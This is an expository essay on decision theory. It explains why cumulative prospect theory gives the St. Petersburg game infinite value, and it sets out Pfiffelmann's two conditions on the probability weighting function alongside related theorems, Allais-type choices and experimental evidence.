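# Pfiffelmann on Probability Weighting and the St. Petersburg Game in Cumulative Prospect Theory

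## The St. Petersburg game and why standard cumulative prospect theory gives it infinite value

The St. Petersburg game is a gamble with infinite expected value that hardly anyone would pay much to play. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n dollars if the first head comes on toss n. Decision theorists have used the game as a test case for nearly three centuries, because a theory of how people choose under risk should not give it an enormous value. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), is the leading theory of how people actually make such choices, but with its usual parameters it gives the game infinite value. In a 2011 paper in *Theory and Decision*, Marie Pfiffelmann rejected two earlier repairs and proposed another, which changes how CPT treats very small probabilities but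 aims to keep its explanation of why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

### The game and Bernoulli's answer

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. In this game, heads first comes up on toss n with probability 2^(−n) and pays 2^n dollars, so each possible toss adds 2^(−n) × 2^n = 1 dollar, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. Someone who maximised expected value would pay any amount to play once. Yet the player wins only $2 half of the time, and no more than $4 three-quarters of the time.

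Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713, in a letter about a game with dice, and Cramér recast it with a coin in 1728. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Cramér also solved it by arguing that sensible people value money for the use they can make of it, which does not grow in proportion to the amount. Cramér's game paid 1, 2, 4 and so on coins, half the prizes above. If the usefulness of money grows as the square root of the amount, the expected usefulness of the winnings is about 1.71, which makes the game as useful as about 2.9 coins for certain. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, reached the same idea independently, using a logarithm instead of the square root. He published it in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name.

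Both functions are concave, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The prizes still double from toss to toss, but their utilities grow more slowly than the probabilities shrink, so the contributions shrink toward zero and the sum is finite. If the logarithm applies to the prize alone (Bernoulli applied it to the player's total wealth), the game is worth exactly $4.

Even a slightly concave value function makes the game's value finite if the probabilities are left unweighted. With v(x) = x^0.88, the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, toss n contributes 2^(0.88n) × 2^(−n) = 2^(−0.12n), about 8% less than the toss before it. The sum is 1/(2^0.12 − 1), or about 11.53. The certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money with the same value, is 11.53^(1/0.88), or about $16.09. That may be more than most people would offer, but it is not an absurd price. The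 infinite value must therefore come from what CPT does to the probabilities.

### The parts of cumulative prospect theory

Expected utility theory, which grew out of Bernoulli's answer, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability. In CPT, people instead value each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and multiply that value by a decision weight that can differ a good deal from the outcome's probability.

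The value function v(x) is x^α for gains and −λ(−x)^β for losses. Tversky and Kahneman obtained median estimates from their experiment of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ, so a loss counts for a little over twice as much as an equal gain. Every prize in the St. Petersburg game is a gain, so of these parameters only α matters if we calculate the game's certainty equivalent and don't enter the fee as a loss.

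The weighting function w turns probabilities into subjective weights. Tversky and Kahneman used the form

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains. If γ were 1, w(p) would simply equal p. At 0.61 the curve has the shape of an inverted S: a 1% chance receives a weight of about 0.055, an even chance about 0.42, and a 99% chance about 0.91.

Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 transformed the probability of each outcome separately, which could make a gamble look better than another that was at least as good in every respect. The 1992 version is called "cumulative" because it ranks the outcomes and applies w to the probability of doing at least as well as each one. An outcome's decision weight is the difference between two successive values of w. In the St. Petersburg game, for example, the chance of winning at least $8 is 1/4 and the chance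 of winning more than $8 is 1/8, so the $8 prize receives a weight of w(1/4) − w(1/8), or about 0.083, compared with its actual probability of 0.125.

How much w overweights the rarest events depends on its slope at zero, the limit of w(p)/p as p approaches zero. With γ = 0.61, this ratio is about 5.5 at a probability of one in a hundred, 219 at one in a million and more than 3,000 at one in a billion. The ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the slope is infinite.

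Tversky and Kahneman had good reasons for a curve that rises steeply near zero. They asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and a series of sure amounts, and inferred the certainty equivalent of each gamble from the choices. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5, but a 95% chance of winning $100 at only $78. The pattern reversed for losses, with a 5% chance of losing $100 judged as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance as bad as a sure loss of $84. People thus seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed this full fourfold pattern.

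A concave value function cannot explain the gambling by itself. With v(x) = x^0.88 and unweighted probabilities, a 5% chance of $100 would be worth $3.32. The fitted weight w(0.05) is about 0.13, which raises the gamble's worth to about $10. That is less than the $14 the students gave, but above the expected value of $5. Flattening the weighting function to give the St. Petersburg game a finite value therefore risks losing this explanation of gambling.

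### The sum and the condition for a finite value

The chance of winning at least 2^n dollars is 2^(1−n), and the chance of winning more is 2^(−n). The CPT value of the game is therefore the sum, over n = 1, 2, 3, …, of

v(2^n) × [w(2^(1−n)) − w(2^(−n))].

In 2005 Blavatskyy, in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, worked out how the terms of this sum behave when n is large. For tiny p the denominator of w is close to 1, because p^γ is close to 0 and (1 − p)^γ close to 1. Hence w(p) is close to p^γ. The decision weight of the nth prize is then about 2^((1−n)γ) − 2^(−nγ), which equals (2^γ − 1) × 2^(−γn). Multiply this by v(2^n) = 2^(αn) and the nth term becomes

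(2^γ − 1) × 2^((α−γ)n).

This is a geometric series in which each term is 2^(α−γ) times the previous one, so its sum is finite only if α is less than γ. If the two are equal, the late terms neither grow nor shrink, and the sum is infinite. The approximation is poor for the first few tosses, but a finite number of terms cannot affect whether the series converges.

With the 1992 estimates, α − γ is 0.27, so each late term is about 2^0.27, or 1.21, times the one before. Doubling the prize multiplies its value by 1.84, and halving a probability near zero multiplies its weight by about 0.655, which together give the factor of 1.21. If the weight were halved too, the terms would shrink. The table below shows the terms for α = 0.88, first with plain probabilities and then with the weighting function at γ = 0.61.

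| Toss n | Prize | Decision weight divided by probability | Term with plain probabilities | Term with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 2 | $4 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 3 | $8 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 5 | $32 | 1.42 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 10 | $1,024 | 7.4 | 0.44 | 3.2 |
| 20 | $1.05 million | 117 | 0.19 | 22 |
| 30 | $1.07 billion | 1,750 | 0.08 | 144 |

The fairly likely prizes of $4 and $8 get less weight than their probabilities. Prizes are overweighted from the fifth toss on, and the overweighting grows without limit. For the game to have a finite value, the utility function must be, as Blavatskyy puts it, concave relative to the weighting function. A mild curve such as x^0.88 is not concave enough to offset the extra weight on the tail.

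### What the estimates imply

Whether CPT gives the game infinite value depends on the parameters estimated from people's choices. Blavatskyy collected estimates from eight studies: Tversky and Kahneman's own, Camerer and Ho (1994), Tversky and Fox (1995), Wu and Gonzalez (1996), Abdellaoui (2000), Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), Kilka and Weber (2001), and Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber (2003). Some of them fitted Goldstein and Einhorn's weighting function instead, δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ), which is close to δp^γ for tiny p. The constant δ rescales every late term by the same factor, so the value is again finite only if α is less than γ. The last column applies the growth factor 2^(α−γ) to each study, using the Tversky–Kahneman γ where there is one.

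| Study | α | γ, Tversky–Kahneman form | γ, Goldstein–Einhorn form | Change from one late term to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.88 | 0.61 | – | +21% |
| Camerer and Ho | 0.37 | 0.56 | – | −12% |
| Tversky and Fox | 0.88 | – | 0.69 | +14% |
| Wu and Gonzalez | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.68 | −12% |
| Abdellaoui | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +22% |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 | +7% |
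| Kilka and Weber | 0.76–1.00 | – | 0.30–0.51 | +19% or more |
| Abdellaoui, Vossmann and Weber | 0.91 | – | 0.76 | +11% |

Only the estimates from Camerer and Ho and from Wu and Gonzalez meet the condition. Their value functions are far more curved than the rest, with exponents of 0.37 and 0.52, while every other study has at least 0.76. Their weighting functions are not unusual (Camerer and Ho's γ is lower than Tversky and Kahneman's). With these estimates, the full sum gives the game a price of about $19 and $16, respectively.

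Eight studies are a small sample. In *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues gathered 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that the average pattern is consistent with diminishing sensitivity to both outcomes and probabilities. In the formulas above, this means that α and γ are both below 1, but it doesn't establish which is smaller.

A defender of CPT can also object that nobody fitted these curves to events as rare as those that make the value infinite. The lowest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment was 1% and the largest prize was $400. In the St. Petersburg game, the chance of reaching a given toss first drops below 1% at the eighth toss, and the prize passes $400 at the ninth. The infinite value therefore comes entirely from outcomes outside the range of the 1992 data. Tversky and Kahneman recommended their formula as a good approximation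 for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether. The objection is fair, but lottery jackpots also lie outside that range, and without a usable formula there, CPT cannot put a price on a ticket.

### Large prices without infinity

Nobody could offer the unlimited game, because no bank could honour the larger prizes, but standard CPT also prices a capped version far above its expected payoff. In a chapter of *Paradoxes, Prices, and Preferences* written with Maik Dierkes, Sejdiu (2019) limits the game to 29 tosses. A player who throws 29 tails in a row receives the top prize of 2^30 dollars, a little over a billion. The first 29 prizes contribute $1 each to the expected payoff and the top prize contributes $2, for a total of $31. With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, Dierkes and Sejdiu compute a CPT price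 of $2,899.88, about 93 times the expected payoff.

More than a third of the value behind that price comes from the top prize. The chance of winning it is one in 537 million, and the weighting function multiplies that chance by about 2,500. A cap makes the price finite, but the top prize's probability is still overweighted, and each further doubling of that prize raises the price again. CPT can also assign infinite value to a gamble whose expected value is finite, as Rieger and Wang (2006) showed in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*.

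Meeting Blavatskyy's condition does not guarantee a sensible price either. Dierkes and Sejdiu tried the hypothetical pair α = 0.50 and γ = 0.61, which satisfies the condition and gives the uncapped game a price of about $38. But for every cap from 2^7 dollars ($128) to 2^29 dollars (about $537 million), the price of the capped game exceeds its expected payoff. Someone with these parameters would pay a premium to take the risk, while the puzzle since 1713 has been that people want a steep discount.

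## Pfiffelmann's two conditions on the probability weighting function

Rieger and Wang found that a gamble with a finite expected value can have an infinite subjective value under CPT. CPT therefore cannot be defended by arguing that a theory of real choices need not cover gambles with infinite expected values because no real gamble has one. That defence works for expected utility theory because, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1974, a concave utility function gives a finite expected utility to any gamble whose expected value is finite.

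For example, if the prize in the coin game grows by 70% with each toss instead of doubling, the player wins 1.7^n dollars when the first head comes on toss n. The expected value is 0.85 + 0.85² + 0.85³ + …, or $5.67. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, however, each late prize has about 1.595 times the value of the one before and about 0.655 times its decision weight. The terms therefore grow by about 4.5% per toss, and the sum is infinite. Rieger and Wang's own example is a continuous gamble in which the density of prizes above 1 falls as x^(−q), with q just above 2.

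### Rieger and Wang's theorem and four remedies

Their theorem gives a condition that rules out such cases. Suppose that v grows like x^α for large gains and falls like −|x|^β for large losses. Suppose also that a very small chance p of a gain gets a weight roughly proportional to p^γ, and the same chance of a loss gets a weight roughly proportional to p^(γ*). Then every gamble with a finite expected value has a finite CPT value if α is less than γ and β is less than γ*.

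Rieger and Wang state this differently because they apply w to the probability of getting a given outcome or a worse one. For gains, the best prizes are then where that probability is close to one. The corresponding function in Tversky and Kahneman's convention is 1 − w(1 − p), whose slope at zero equals the slope of w at one. The two conventions agree for losses.

The condition on gains works because a finite mean limits the chance of large wins. If a gamble offers only gains and has mean m, the chance of winning at least x cannot exceed m/x, since otherwise those wins alone would push the mean above m. For large x, the weight on winning at least x is therefore at most roughly proportional to x^(−γ). Each extra dollar beyond x adds value in proportion to x^(α−1). The CPT value adds up this weight times the added value over all x, and it is finite if α is below γ because the total of x^(α−γ−1)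 over large x is then finite.

The theorem does not cover the St. Petersburg game, because the game's expected value is infinite. Blavatskyy, however, had already derived the same inequality, α < γ, for this game by summing its terms directly. Neither result guarantees that every gamble has a finite value. For example, a game that pays 4^n dollars instead of 2^n has infinite value under the value function x^0.8, even when probabilities are unweighted.

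Rieger and Wang proposed four possible remedies. The first is to admit only gambles that have a largest prize, or whose large prizes become rare exponentially fast. Many applications meet that restriction, but a researcher who uses CPT to search for the best gamble under some constraint may still find one with infinite value. The second is to require α < γ and β < γ*, which most published estimates violate. The third is to use a value function with a ceiling, which works with any weighting function. The fourth is to choose a weighting function whose slopes at zero and one are finite. Such a function is almost a straight line near its ends, so γ and γ* both equal 1 in the theorem, and any α and β below 1 satisfy the two inequalities.

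They offered the simplest polynomial with these properties, the cubic

w(p) = p + K × p(1 − p)(a − p), where K = 3(1 − b)/(a² − a + 1),

and a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The curve overweights probabilities below a and underweights those above it, and it bends less as b approaches 1. Changing to Tversky and Kahneman's convention replaces a with 1 − a, so the curve with a = 1/2 stays as it is. If b is also 1/2, the formula becomes w(p) = 2p − 3p² + 2p³, with a slope of 2 at zero. Rieger and Wang had a second reason to look for a new formula: the 1992 function actually decreases over part of its range when its γ is below about 0.28, although most estimates of γ are higher than that.

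### The objection from gambling and insurance

Pfiffelmann objected that these repairs stop CPT from explaining both gambling and insurance. The abstracts of the 2007 working paper, *How to solve the St Petersburg Paradox in Rank-Dependent Models?*, and of the 2011 article version state this objection without a formula. The derivation and prices that follow are illustrations and not Pfiffelmann's own.

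Consider a gamble that pays X dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its CPT value is w(p) × X^α, so its certainty equivalent is X × w(p)^(1/α). A person will pay more than the expected value, pX, only if w(p)^(1/α) is greater than p, or equivalently if

w(p) > p^α.

The inequality no longer depends on the size of the prize. The curvature of v lowers the price of the gamble, the overweighting of p raises it, and the inequality shows which effect is stronger.

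With the 1992 weighting function, w(p) is close to p^γ when p is small, and it never exceeds p^γ because the denominator of the formula is never less than 1. If α is below γ, then p^γ is smaller than p^α for every p between 0 and 1, so the inequality always fails. A person who satisfies Blavatskyy's condition with this function will therefore not pay more than the expected value for any chance of a single prize. If α is above γ, people will overpay for sufficiently rare prizes, but the St. Petersburg game has infinite value again.

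With the 1992 estimates, a 1% chance of $100 is worth about $3.72, well over its expected value of $1. With the two sets of estimates that satisfy Blavatskyy's condition, it is worth about 7 cents (Camerer and Ho) or 17 cents (Wu and Gonzalez), because their value functions are too curved for the overweighting of the 1% chance to offset.

Insurance works the same way if people count the premium as a loss. Someone who faces a loss of L dollars with probability p will pay up to L × w(p)^(1/β) to remove it, where w is now the weighting function for losses. That exceeds the fair premium, pL, only if w(p) > p^β. Loss aversion does not affect this condition, because λ multiplies both the premium and the loss.

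The fair premium for insuring a $300,000 house against a 1-in-1,000 chance of total loss is $300. With the 1992 estimates for losses, β = 0.88 and γ* = 0.69, the owner would pay up to about $1,316. If β fell to 0.50, which would satisfy the theorem's condition on losses, the owner would pay only about $21. The St. Petersburg game does not require this change, since all its prizes are gains. The condition on losses keeps the mirror image of the game, in which every prize is a loss, from being infinitely bad.

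### How far the objection applies to the cubic

The cubic is harder to dismiss, because it leaves α at 0.88. With a = b = 1/2, a 1% chance of $100 is worth about $1.15, which is more than its expected value. A 5% chance of $100 is worth $6.71 and a 95% chance $89.53, whereas the median student in the 1992 experiment gave $14 and $78. The cubic therefore puts both values on the same side of expected value as the students did, but its value for the 5% chance is much too low. Applied to losses with the same exponent, it gives the same two amounts, which are closer to the students' answers of $8 and $84.

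The cubic has the opposite effect for rarer events. Under it, a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 is worth about $0.86, less than its expected value of $1, and the owner of the $300,000 house would pay only about $257 for insurance with a fair premium of $300. With α = 0.88, people are risk seeking under this cubic when the chance of a prize is between about 1 in 310 and 40%, and risk averse when it is smaller. Pfiffelmann's objection therefore applies fully to the restriction α < γ, but applies to the cubic only for rare events, which include lottery jackpots and many of the disasters that people insure against.

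Changing a and b helps only a little. The slope at zero is 1 + Ka, which stays below 4 for every permitted pair, so with α = 0.88 no curve in the family makes a fair ticket attractive at odds longer than about 1 in 104,000. For the steepest curves, the value of a is close to 1, so they overweight almost every probability and would remove most of the caution people show about likely gains.

### The two conditions

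In response, Pfiffelmann required the weighting function to meet two conditions. Its slope at zero must be finite, so that every gamble with a finite expected value has a finite CPT value. The weighting must also be, in the words of the 2007 abstract, "strong enough to overcome the concavity of the value function", so that CPT still explains the fourfold pattern.

Rieger and Wang had already stated the first condition when they listed finite slopes among the properties of a satisfactory weighting function. They and Blavatskyy had also independently found the restriction α < γ. Pfiffelmann's contribution was to require the same function to meet both conditions, and so to consider the minimum overweighting needed as well as the maximum allowed.

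If w has a finite slope s at zero, then w(p) is close to s × p for tiny p, and each late term of the St. Petersburg sum is about s times what it would be with unweighted probabilities. This constant factor does not stop the terms from shrinking, so the sum is finite for any α below 1. The argument relies on the power form of v, and Sejdiu gives a concave value function for which a finite slope is not enough to make the sum finite.

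In 2006, Pfiffelmann's *Which Optimal Design For LLDAs?* had already replaced the usual weighting functions with one that keeps the inverted S shape but has a finite slope at zero. The paper used CPT to design lottery-linked deposit accounts, which pay interest through a prize draw instead of at a fixed rate.

A simple design problem shows why the slope matters there. Suppose a bank can spend an average of m dollars per saver on a single prize, so a prize won with probability p is worth m/p. The saver's value is w(p) × (m/p)^α. With the 1992 curve, this is close to m^α × p^(γ−α) for small p. Because γ is below α, the value grows without limit as p shrinks, so the bank could always do better with a larger and rarer jackpot, and no best design exists. With a finite slope s, the value is close to s × m^α × p^(1−α) for small p. This shrinks to zero, so at some point a rarer prize becomes less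 attractive. Under the cubic with a = b = 1/2, the best chance is about 8%, which is too high for a jackpot. In a later paper on the same products, *What is the optimal design for lottery-linked savings programmes?* (2013), Pfiffelmann concluded that savers will give up small and medium prizes for a larger grand prize. A finite slope allows a best design to exist, but the weighting must still be fairly strong for that design to look like a lottery.

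### How steep the slope must be, and what it does to the price

When w(p) is close to s × p, the inequality w(p) > p^α becomes s > p^(α−1), which quantifies the second condition. The odds of matching six numbers drawn from 49 are roughly 1 in 14 million. At those odds and α = 0.88, a person will accept a fair ticket only if the slope s is above about 7.2. Real lotteries are worse than fair, and if one pays out half of what it takes in, the slope must be above about 13. At α = 0.50, where the value function is more curved, even the fair ticket needs a slope of more than 3,700.

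No finite slope s is steep enough for every lottery, because p^(α−1) grows without limit as p shrinks. Once it exceeds s, people refuse even fair tickets. With a power value function, Pfiffelmann's two conditions therefore cannot both hold for all small probabilities, and the second makes sense only over some range. This may not matter much, since Tversky and Kahneman themselves allowed that people sometimes ignore very small probabilities, and nobody sells tickets at unlimited odds. But a modeller still has to decide where the range ends, and a finite slope alone does not determine where.

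Satisfying the second condition also raises the certainty equivalent of the St. Petersburg game, to about $29 under the cubic with slope 2, compared with $16 for unweighted probabilities. Replacing the lowest part of the 1992 curve, which covers only the rarest events, with a straight line down to zero shows the effect of a steeper slope. The new curve still matches the 1992 function at every probability in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, where the smallest was 1%. The table below compares two such curves with the others, using α = 0.88 throughout. The ticket offers a 1-in-14-million chance of $14 million, so its expected value is $1.

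| Weighting function | Slope at zero | Worth of the ticket | Worth of the St. Petersburg game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, w(p) = p | 1 | $0.11 | $16 |
| Cubic, a = b = 1/2 | 2 | $0.23 | $29 |
| 1992 curve, straight below 1 in 256 | 8.3 | $1.17 | $100 |
| 1992 curve, straight below 1 in 1,024 | 14.6 | $2.23 | $161 |
| 1992 curve, unchanged | infinite | $156 | infinite |

The unchanged 1992 curve gives unrealistic values for the ticket as well as the game, since nobody pays $156 for a lottery ticket with an expected value of $1. Straightening the curve near zero brings the ticket down to a believable price, but the game is still worth $100 or more. That value is finite, but far above the small sums people will pay to play.

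Part of that $100 arises because the 1992 curve overweights chances of around 1% by more than the second condition requires. Suppose instead that a person only just accepts every fair ticket from 1 in 8 down to 1 in 14 million, so that w(p) equals p^0.88 over that range, and that the curve is a straight line below it. With the 1992 weights for chances of 1/2 and 1/4, the game is then worth about $50. If α and those two weights stay the same, the game is worth at least this much under any curve that is concave near zero and makes the whole range of tickets acceptable. For the game to be worth less, the person would have to turn down some of the long shots that the second condition was meant to explain.

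## Whether a finite slope at zero is enough: theorems, Allais choices and experiments

With a power value function, a finite slope at zero always gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value. Other value functions need a more general test, which Dierkes and Sejdiu derived by comparing each term of the CPT sum with the one before it. From one toss to the next the prize doubles, which multiplies its value by v(z)/v(z/2), where z is the new prize. The probability halves, and if w is continuous, this multiplies the decision weight of a late prize by roughly w(p/2)/w(p). The terms eventually shrink fast enough for a finite sum if

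limit of w(p/2)/w(p) as p falls to zero < limit of v(z/2)/v(z) as z grows.

If the left side is larger, the value is infinite.

For v(x) = x^α, the right side is 0.5^α. With the 1992 weighting function, the left side is 0.5^γ, so the test reduces to Blavatskyy's condition that α is less than γ. If w has a finite, positive slope at zero, it is almost proportional to p near zero, so the left side is 0.5, which is below 0.5^α for every α below 1.

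A finite slope at zero is not necessary for a finite value, however. Camerer and Ho's estimates combine an infinite slope with a finite value, because 0.5^0.56 (about 0.68) is less than 0.5^0.37 (about 0.77). Functions with an infinite slope also differ in whether they allow a finite value. Drazen Prelec's 1998 function, exp(−(−ln p)^m) with m below 1, has an infinite slope like the 1992 function, but its ratio w(p/2)/w(p) approaches 1 as p approaches zero, so no power value function can make the game's value finite.

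A finite slope is not sufficient for every concave v either. A counterexample is the function David Bell proposed in 1988, v(x) = βx − e^(−αx) + 1, with α and β positive. It is strictly concave but nearly linear for large x, because the exponential term vanishes. If w has slope s at zero, each late prize adds about 2^n × β × s × 2^(−n) = sβ to the sum, which therefore grows without limit. This happens even with unweighted probabilities, where s is 1. Pfiffelmann's first condition still ensures, as intended, that gambles with a finite expected value have a finite CPT value under Bell's function. Ensuring a finite value for the St. Petersburg game requires a further assumption about v.

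Bell's function makes the two limits equal. Equal limits can also give a finite value, although Dierkes and Sejdiu state that equality at any level between 0 and 1 always gives an infinite one. The function v(x) = x/(ln(x + 100))² is also increasing and concave, and with unweighted probabilities both limits are again 0.5. The late terms of the sum shrink roughly as 2/n², so the sum is finite.

### The common ratio effect

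The same two ratios also determine a different kind of choice, which Maurice Allais used in 1953 to challenge expected utility theory. al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, recount a version that Kahneman and Tversky put to 95 people. Offered 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, 80% of them chose the certain amount. Offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under expected utility theory, this divides both expected utilities by four, so it cannot reverse anyone's preference. Economists call the reversal the common ratio effect.

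Dierkes and Sejdiu study a version in which the two gambles have equal expected values. The safer one offers z/2 dollars with probability p, and the riskier one offers z dollars with probability p/2. Kahneman and Tversky had used a z of 6,000. People tend to choose the safer gamble when p is 0.9 and the riskier one when p is 0.002. Under CPT, they choose the riskier gamble if

w(p/2)/w(p) > v(z/2)/v(z).

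This is the convergence test with the inequality reversed. If w has a finite, positive slope at zero, the left side approaches 0.5 as p shrinks. If v is strictly concave and v(0) = 0, half the prize has more than half the value, so the right side is above 0.5. Below some probability, the model therefore wrongly predicts that the person goes back to the safer gamble.

How much this matters depends on where the switch back happens. For α = 0.88, the right side is 0.543. The cubic with slope 2 predicts the safer choice whenever p is below about 11%, so it fails at 0.002. But if the 1992 curve is replaced below 1 in 1,024 by a straight line with a slope of 14.6, its ratio at p = 0.002 is 0.66, so it predicts the riskier choice, as observed. It switches back to the safer choice only when p falls below about 1 in 830, which is less than the 0.002 that Kahneman and Tversky used. This curve is continuous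 and gives the game a finite price of $161, so the observed choices alone do not rule out a finite slope.

### Why no continuous function satisfies both in full

Dierkes and Sejdiu show that no continuous, increasing v and w can produce both a finite value for the game and the common ratio effect at all payoffs, including large ones. Their proof relies on the rule about ties, but the result also follows from a simpler argument that doesn't use that rule.

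In a series of tickets, ticket n offers 2^n dollars with probability 2^(−n), so each ticket has an expected value of $1. If the common ratio effect holds for every sufficiently small probability, however large the prize, then once n is large enough, a person prefers each ticket to the one before because it doubles the prize and halves the chance. The value of the tickets, v(2^n) × w(2^(−n)), therefore never falls toward zero.

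In the St. Petersburg game the chance of getting past toss n is also 2^(−n), and every prize after toss n is larger than 2^n dollars. If w is continuous, the decision weights of those later prizes add up to exactly w(2^(−n)), so together the prizes are worth more than ticket n. Because the tickets keep getting better as n grows, the total value of the prizes after toss n can't shrink to zero, as it would if the game had a finite value.

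The argument requires that people keep preferring the riskier ticket however large the prize becomes. With a power value function, this needs no extra assumption, because v(z/2)/v(z) is the same at every prize. For other functions, it has to be assumed. Dierkes and Sejdiu defend the assumption by pointing out that Allais used payoffs in the millions and that later experiments found fewer reversals when payoffs were small. This evidence supports the assumption for large payoffs, but hardly for unlimited ones.

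They also checked whether the conflict between a finite value for the game and the common ratio effect disappears at ordinary payoffs. A logarithmic value function, ln(1 + x), combined with Prelec's function at m = 0.53, gives the game a finite value and can produce the common ratio effect at a fixed payoff. But with z at $400, the model predicts a switch to the riskier gamble only when p is below about 1 in 22,000, and with z at $6,000, only when p is below about 1 in 14 billion. Real people have already switched when p is 1 in 500. For this pair of functions, the conflict therefore remains at payoffs that experimenters have used.

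### A weighting function that jumps at zero

Dierkes and Sejdiu conclude that w should be discontinuous. Their simplest example sets w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, with w(p) = a + bp in between. Any possible event, however unlikely, then gets a weight of at least a. With a = 0.1, b = 0.8 and v(x) = x^0.7, the person switches from the safer to the riskier gamble at p = 0.42, which fits the common ratio data.

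They report a price of $5.89 for the St. Petersburg game. That calculation uses a + b = 0.9 as the weight of an event with probability 1, although their definition sets that weight to 1. Correcting this adds 0.1 to the weight of the $2 prize and raises the price to about $6.29, which is still believable.

The price rises sharply once the game has a largest prize. In the game capped at 2^30 dollars, the top prize has a chance of 1 in 537 million but a decision weight of just over 0.1. It alone contributes about 0.1 × (2^30)^0.7, or 210,000, to the CPT value, and the certainty equivalent is roughly $40 million. Dierkes and Sejdiu call a price of $2,899.88 from the standard function absurd, and this one is about 14,000 times as high.

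The full game pays at least as much as the capped one however the coin falls, yet its value under this function is $6.29. The unlimited game has no top prize to receive the extra weight of 0.1, so the weights of its prizes add up to only 0.9. For the same reason, the ticket argument does not apply to this function, because it requires the weights of the later prizes to add up to w(2^(−n)). If we valued the full game as the limit of games with higher and higher caps, the answer would be infinite. The appendix to Sejdiu's chapter argues that capping the game does not change the conclusions, but it prices capped games only under four continuous weighting functions, not the jump function.

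The same fault affects the valuation of lottery tickets and insurance. Any chance of a prize is worth at least 0.1^(1/0.7), or 3.7%, of the prize. A 1-in-14-million chance of $14 million would be worth about $520,000. If the function applied to losses in the same way, the owner of a $300,000 house would pay over $11,000 to insure it against any disaster, however remote.

Some field evidence suggests that the weighting function jumps at zero. Barseghyan and colleagues studied the insurance deductibles that more than 4,000 households chose, fitted a quadratic weighting function for probabilities between 0 and 16%, and estimated a weight of 0.061 at zero. But a quadratic cannot bend sharply near zero, so the estimate could be positive even if the true function is continuous and rises very steeply there.

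### What people pay

Finite prices are easy to produce, and experiments suggest that they are a weak test of a theory. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10, then waited a week so that the money would feel like their own before letting them bid for one real play. The game started at $1, half the stakes used here, and the median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people answered a hypothetical version. Their median bid was $1.50, although at least one person offered $50,000.

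When Hayden and Platt changed the first prize, bids changed roughly in proportion, so doubling the median bids gives a fair estimate of about $3 to $3.50 for the game that starts at $2. The finite-slope curves considered earlier give values between $29 and $161 for the same game.

Hayden and Platt also offered hypothetical games that ended after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 flips. The expected payoff rose from $2.50 to $8.50 across these games, but median bids stayed at $1.50 or $2. Hayden and Platt suggest that people bid something close to the median payoff, which lies between $1 and $2 in their game. The bids fit this rule well, though other rules of thumb could produce similar bids. The rare large prizes seem to add very little to people's bids.

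Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, avoided the problem of unlimited prizes by offering only short games for real money. Each game allowed at most n tosses, with n from 1 to 9, and paid 2^k euros if heads first came on toss k and nothing if it never came. The expected payoff was therefore n euros. When n was 3, 80% of participants paid €2.75 to play, but when n was 9, 83% refused to pay €8.75. Both prices were 25 cents below the expected payoff.

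With the 1992 estimates, the nine-toss game is worth about €21, so almost everyone should have accepted. Treating the price as a loss and applying the 1992 estimate of loss aversion does not reverse this prediction. With the same value function but unweighted probabilities, the game is worth about €7.77, so refusing makes sense.

A finite slope at zero cannot correct this error. The rarest prize in the nine-toss game has a probability of 1 in 512, so making the 1992 curve linear below 1 in 1,024 leaves the price at exactly €21. The error comes from overweighting moderately small probabilities, which Pfiffelmann's second condition preserves so that the theory can explain gambling.

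### Ignoring the rarest events

al-Nowaihi and Dhami change the curve near zero in a more drastic way. In al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009), in *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, they start from evidence that people overweight low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. Their 2010 paper describes a function made of three pieces, each of the form exp(−k(−ln p)^m). The middle piece has m below 1 and gives the usual inverted S. The piece nearest zero has m above 1, which makes the slope at zero equal to zero, so the rarest events get almost no weight. The ratio w(p/2)/w(p) then falls to zero, and the game has a finite value under any power value function.

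The main evidence concerns insurance. In experiments that Howard Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1978, people faced losses that differed in size and probability but had the same expected loss. Below a certain probability, the take-up of insurance dropped sharply, even when the premium was subsidised. Standard weighting functions instead imply that people should insure fully against sufficiently unlikely losses, even at unfair premiums and with fixed costs. The new function fits these results better than either the 1992 curve or one whose slope at zero is finite but still steep.

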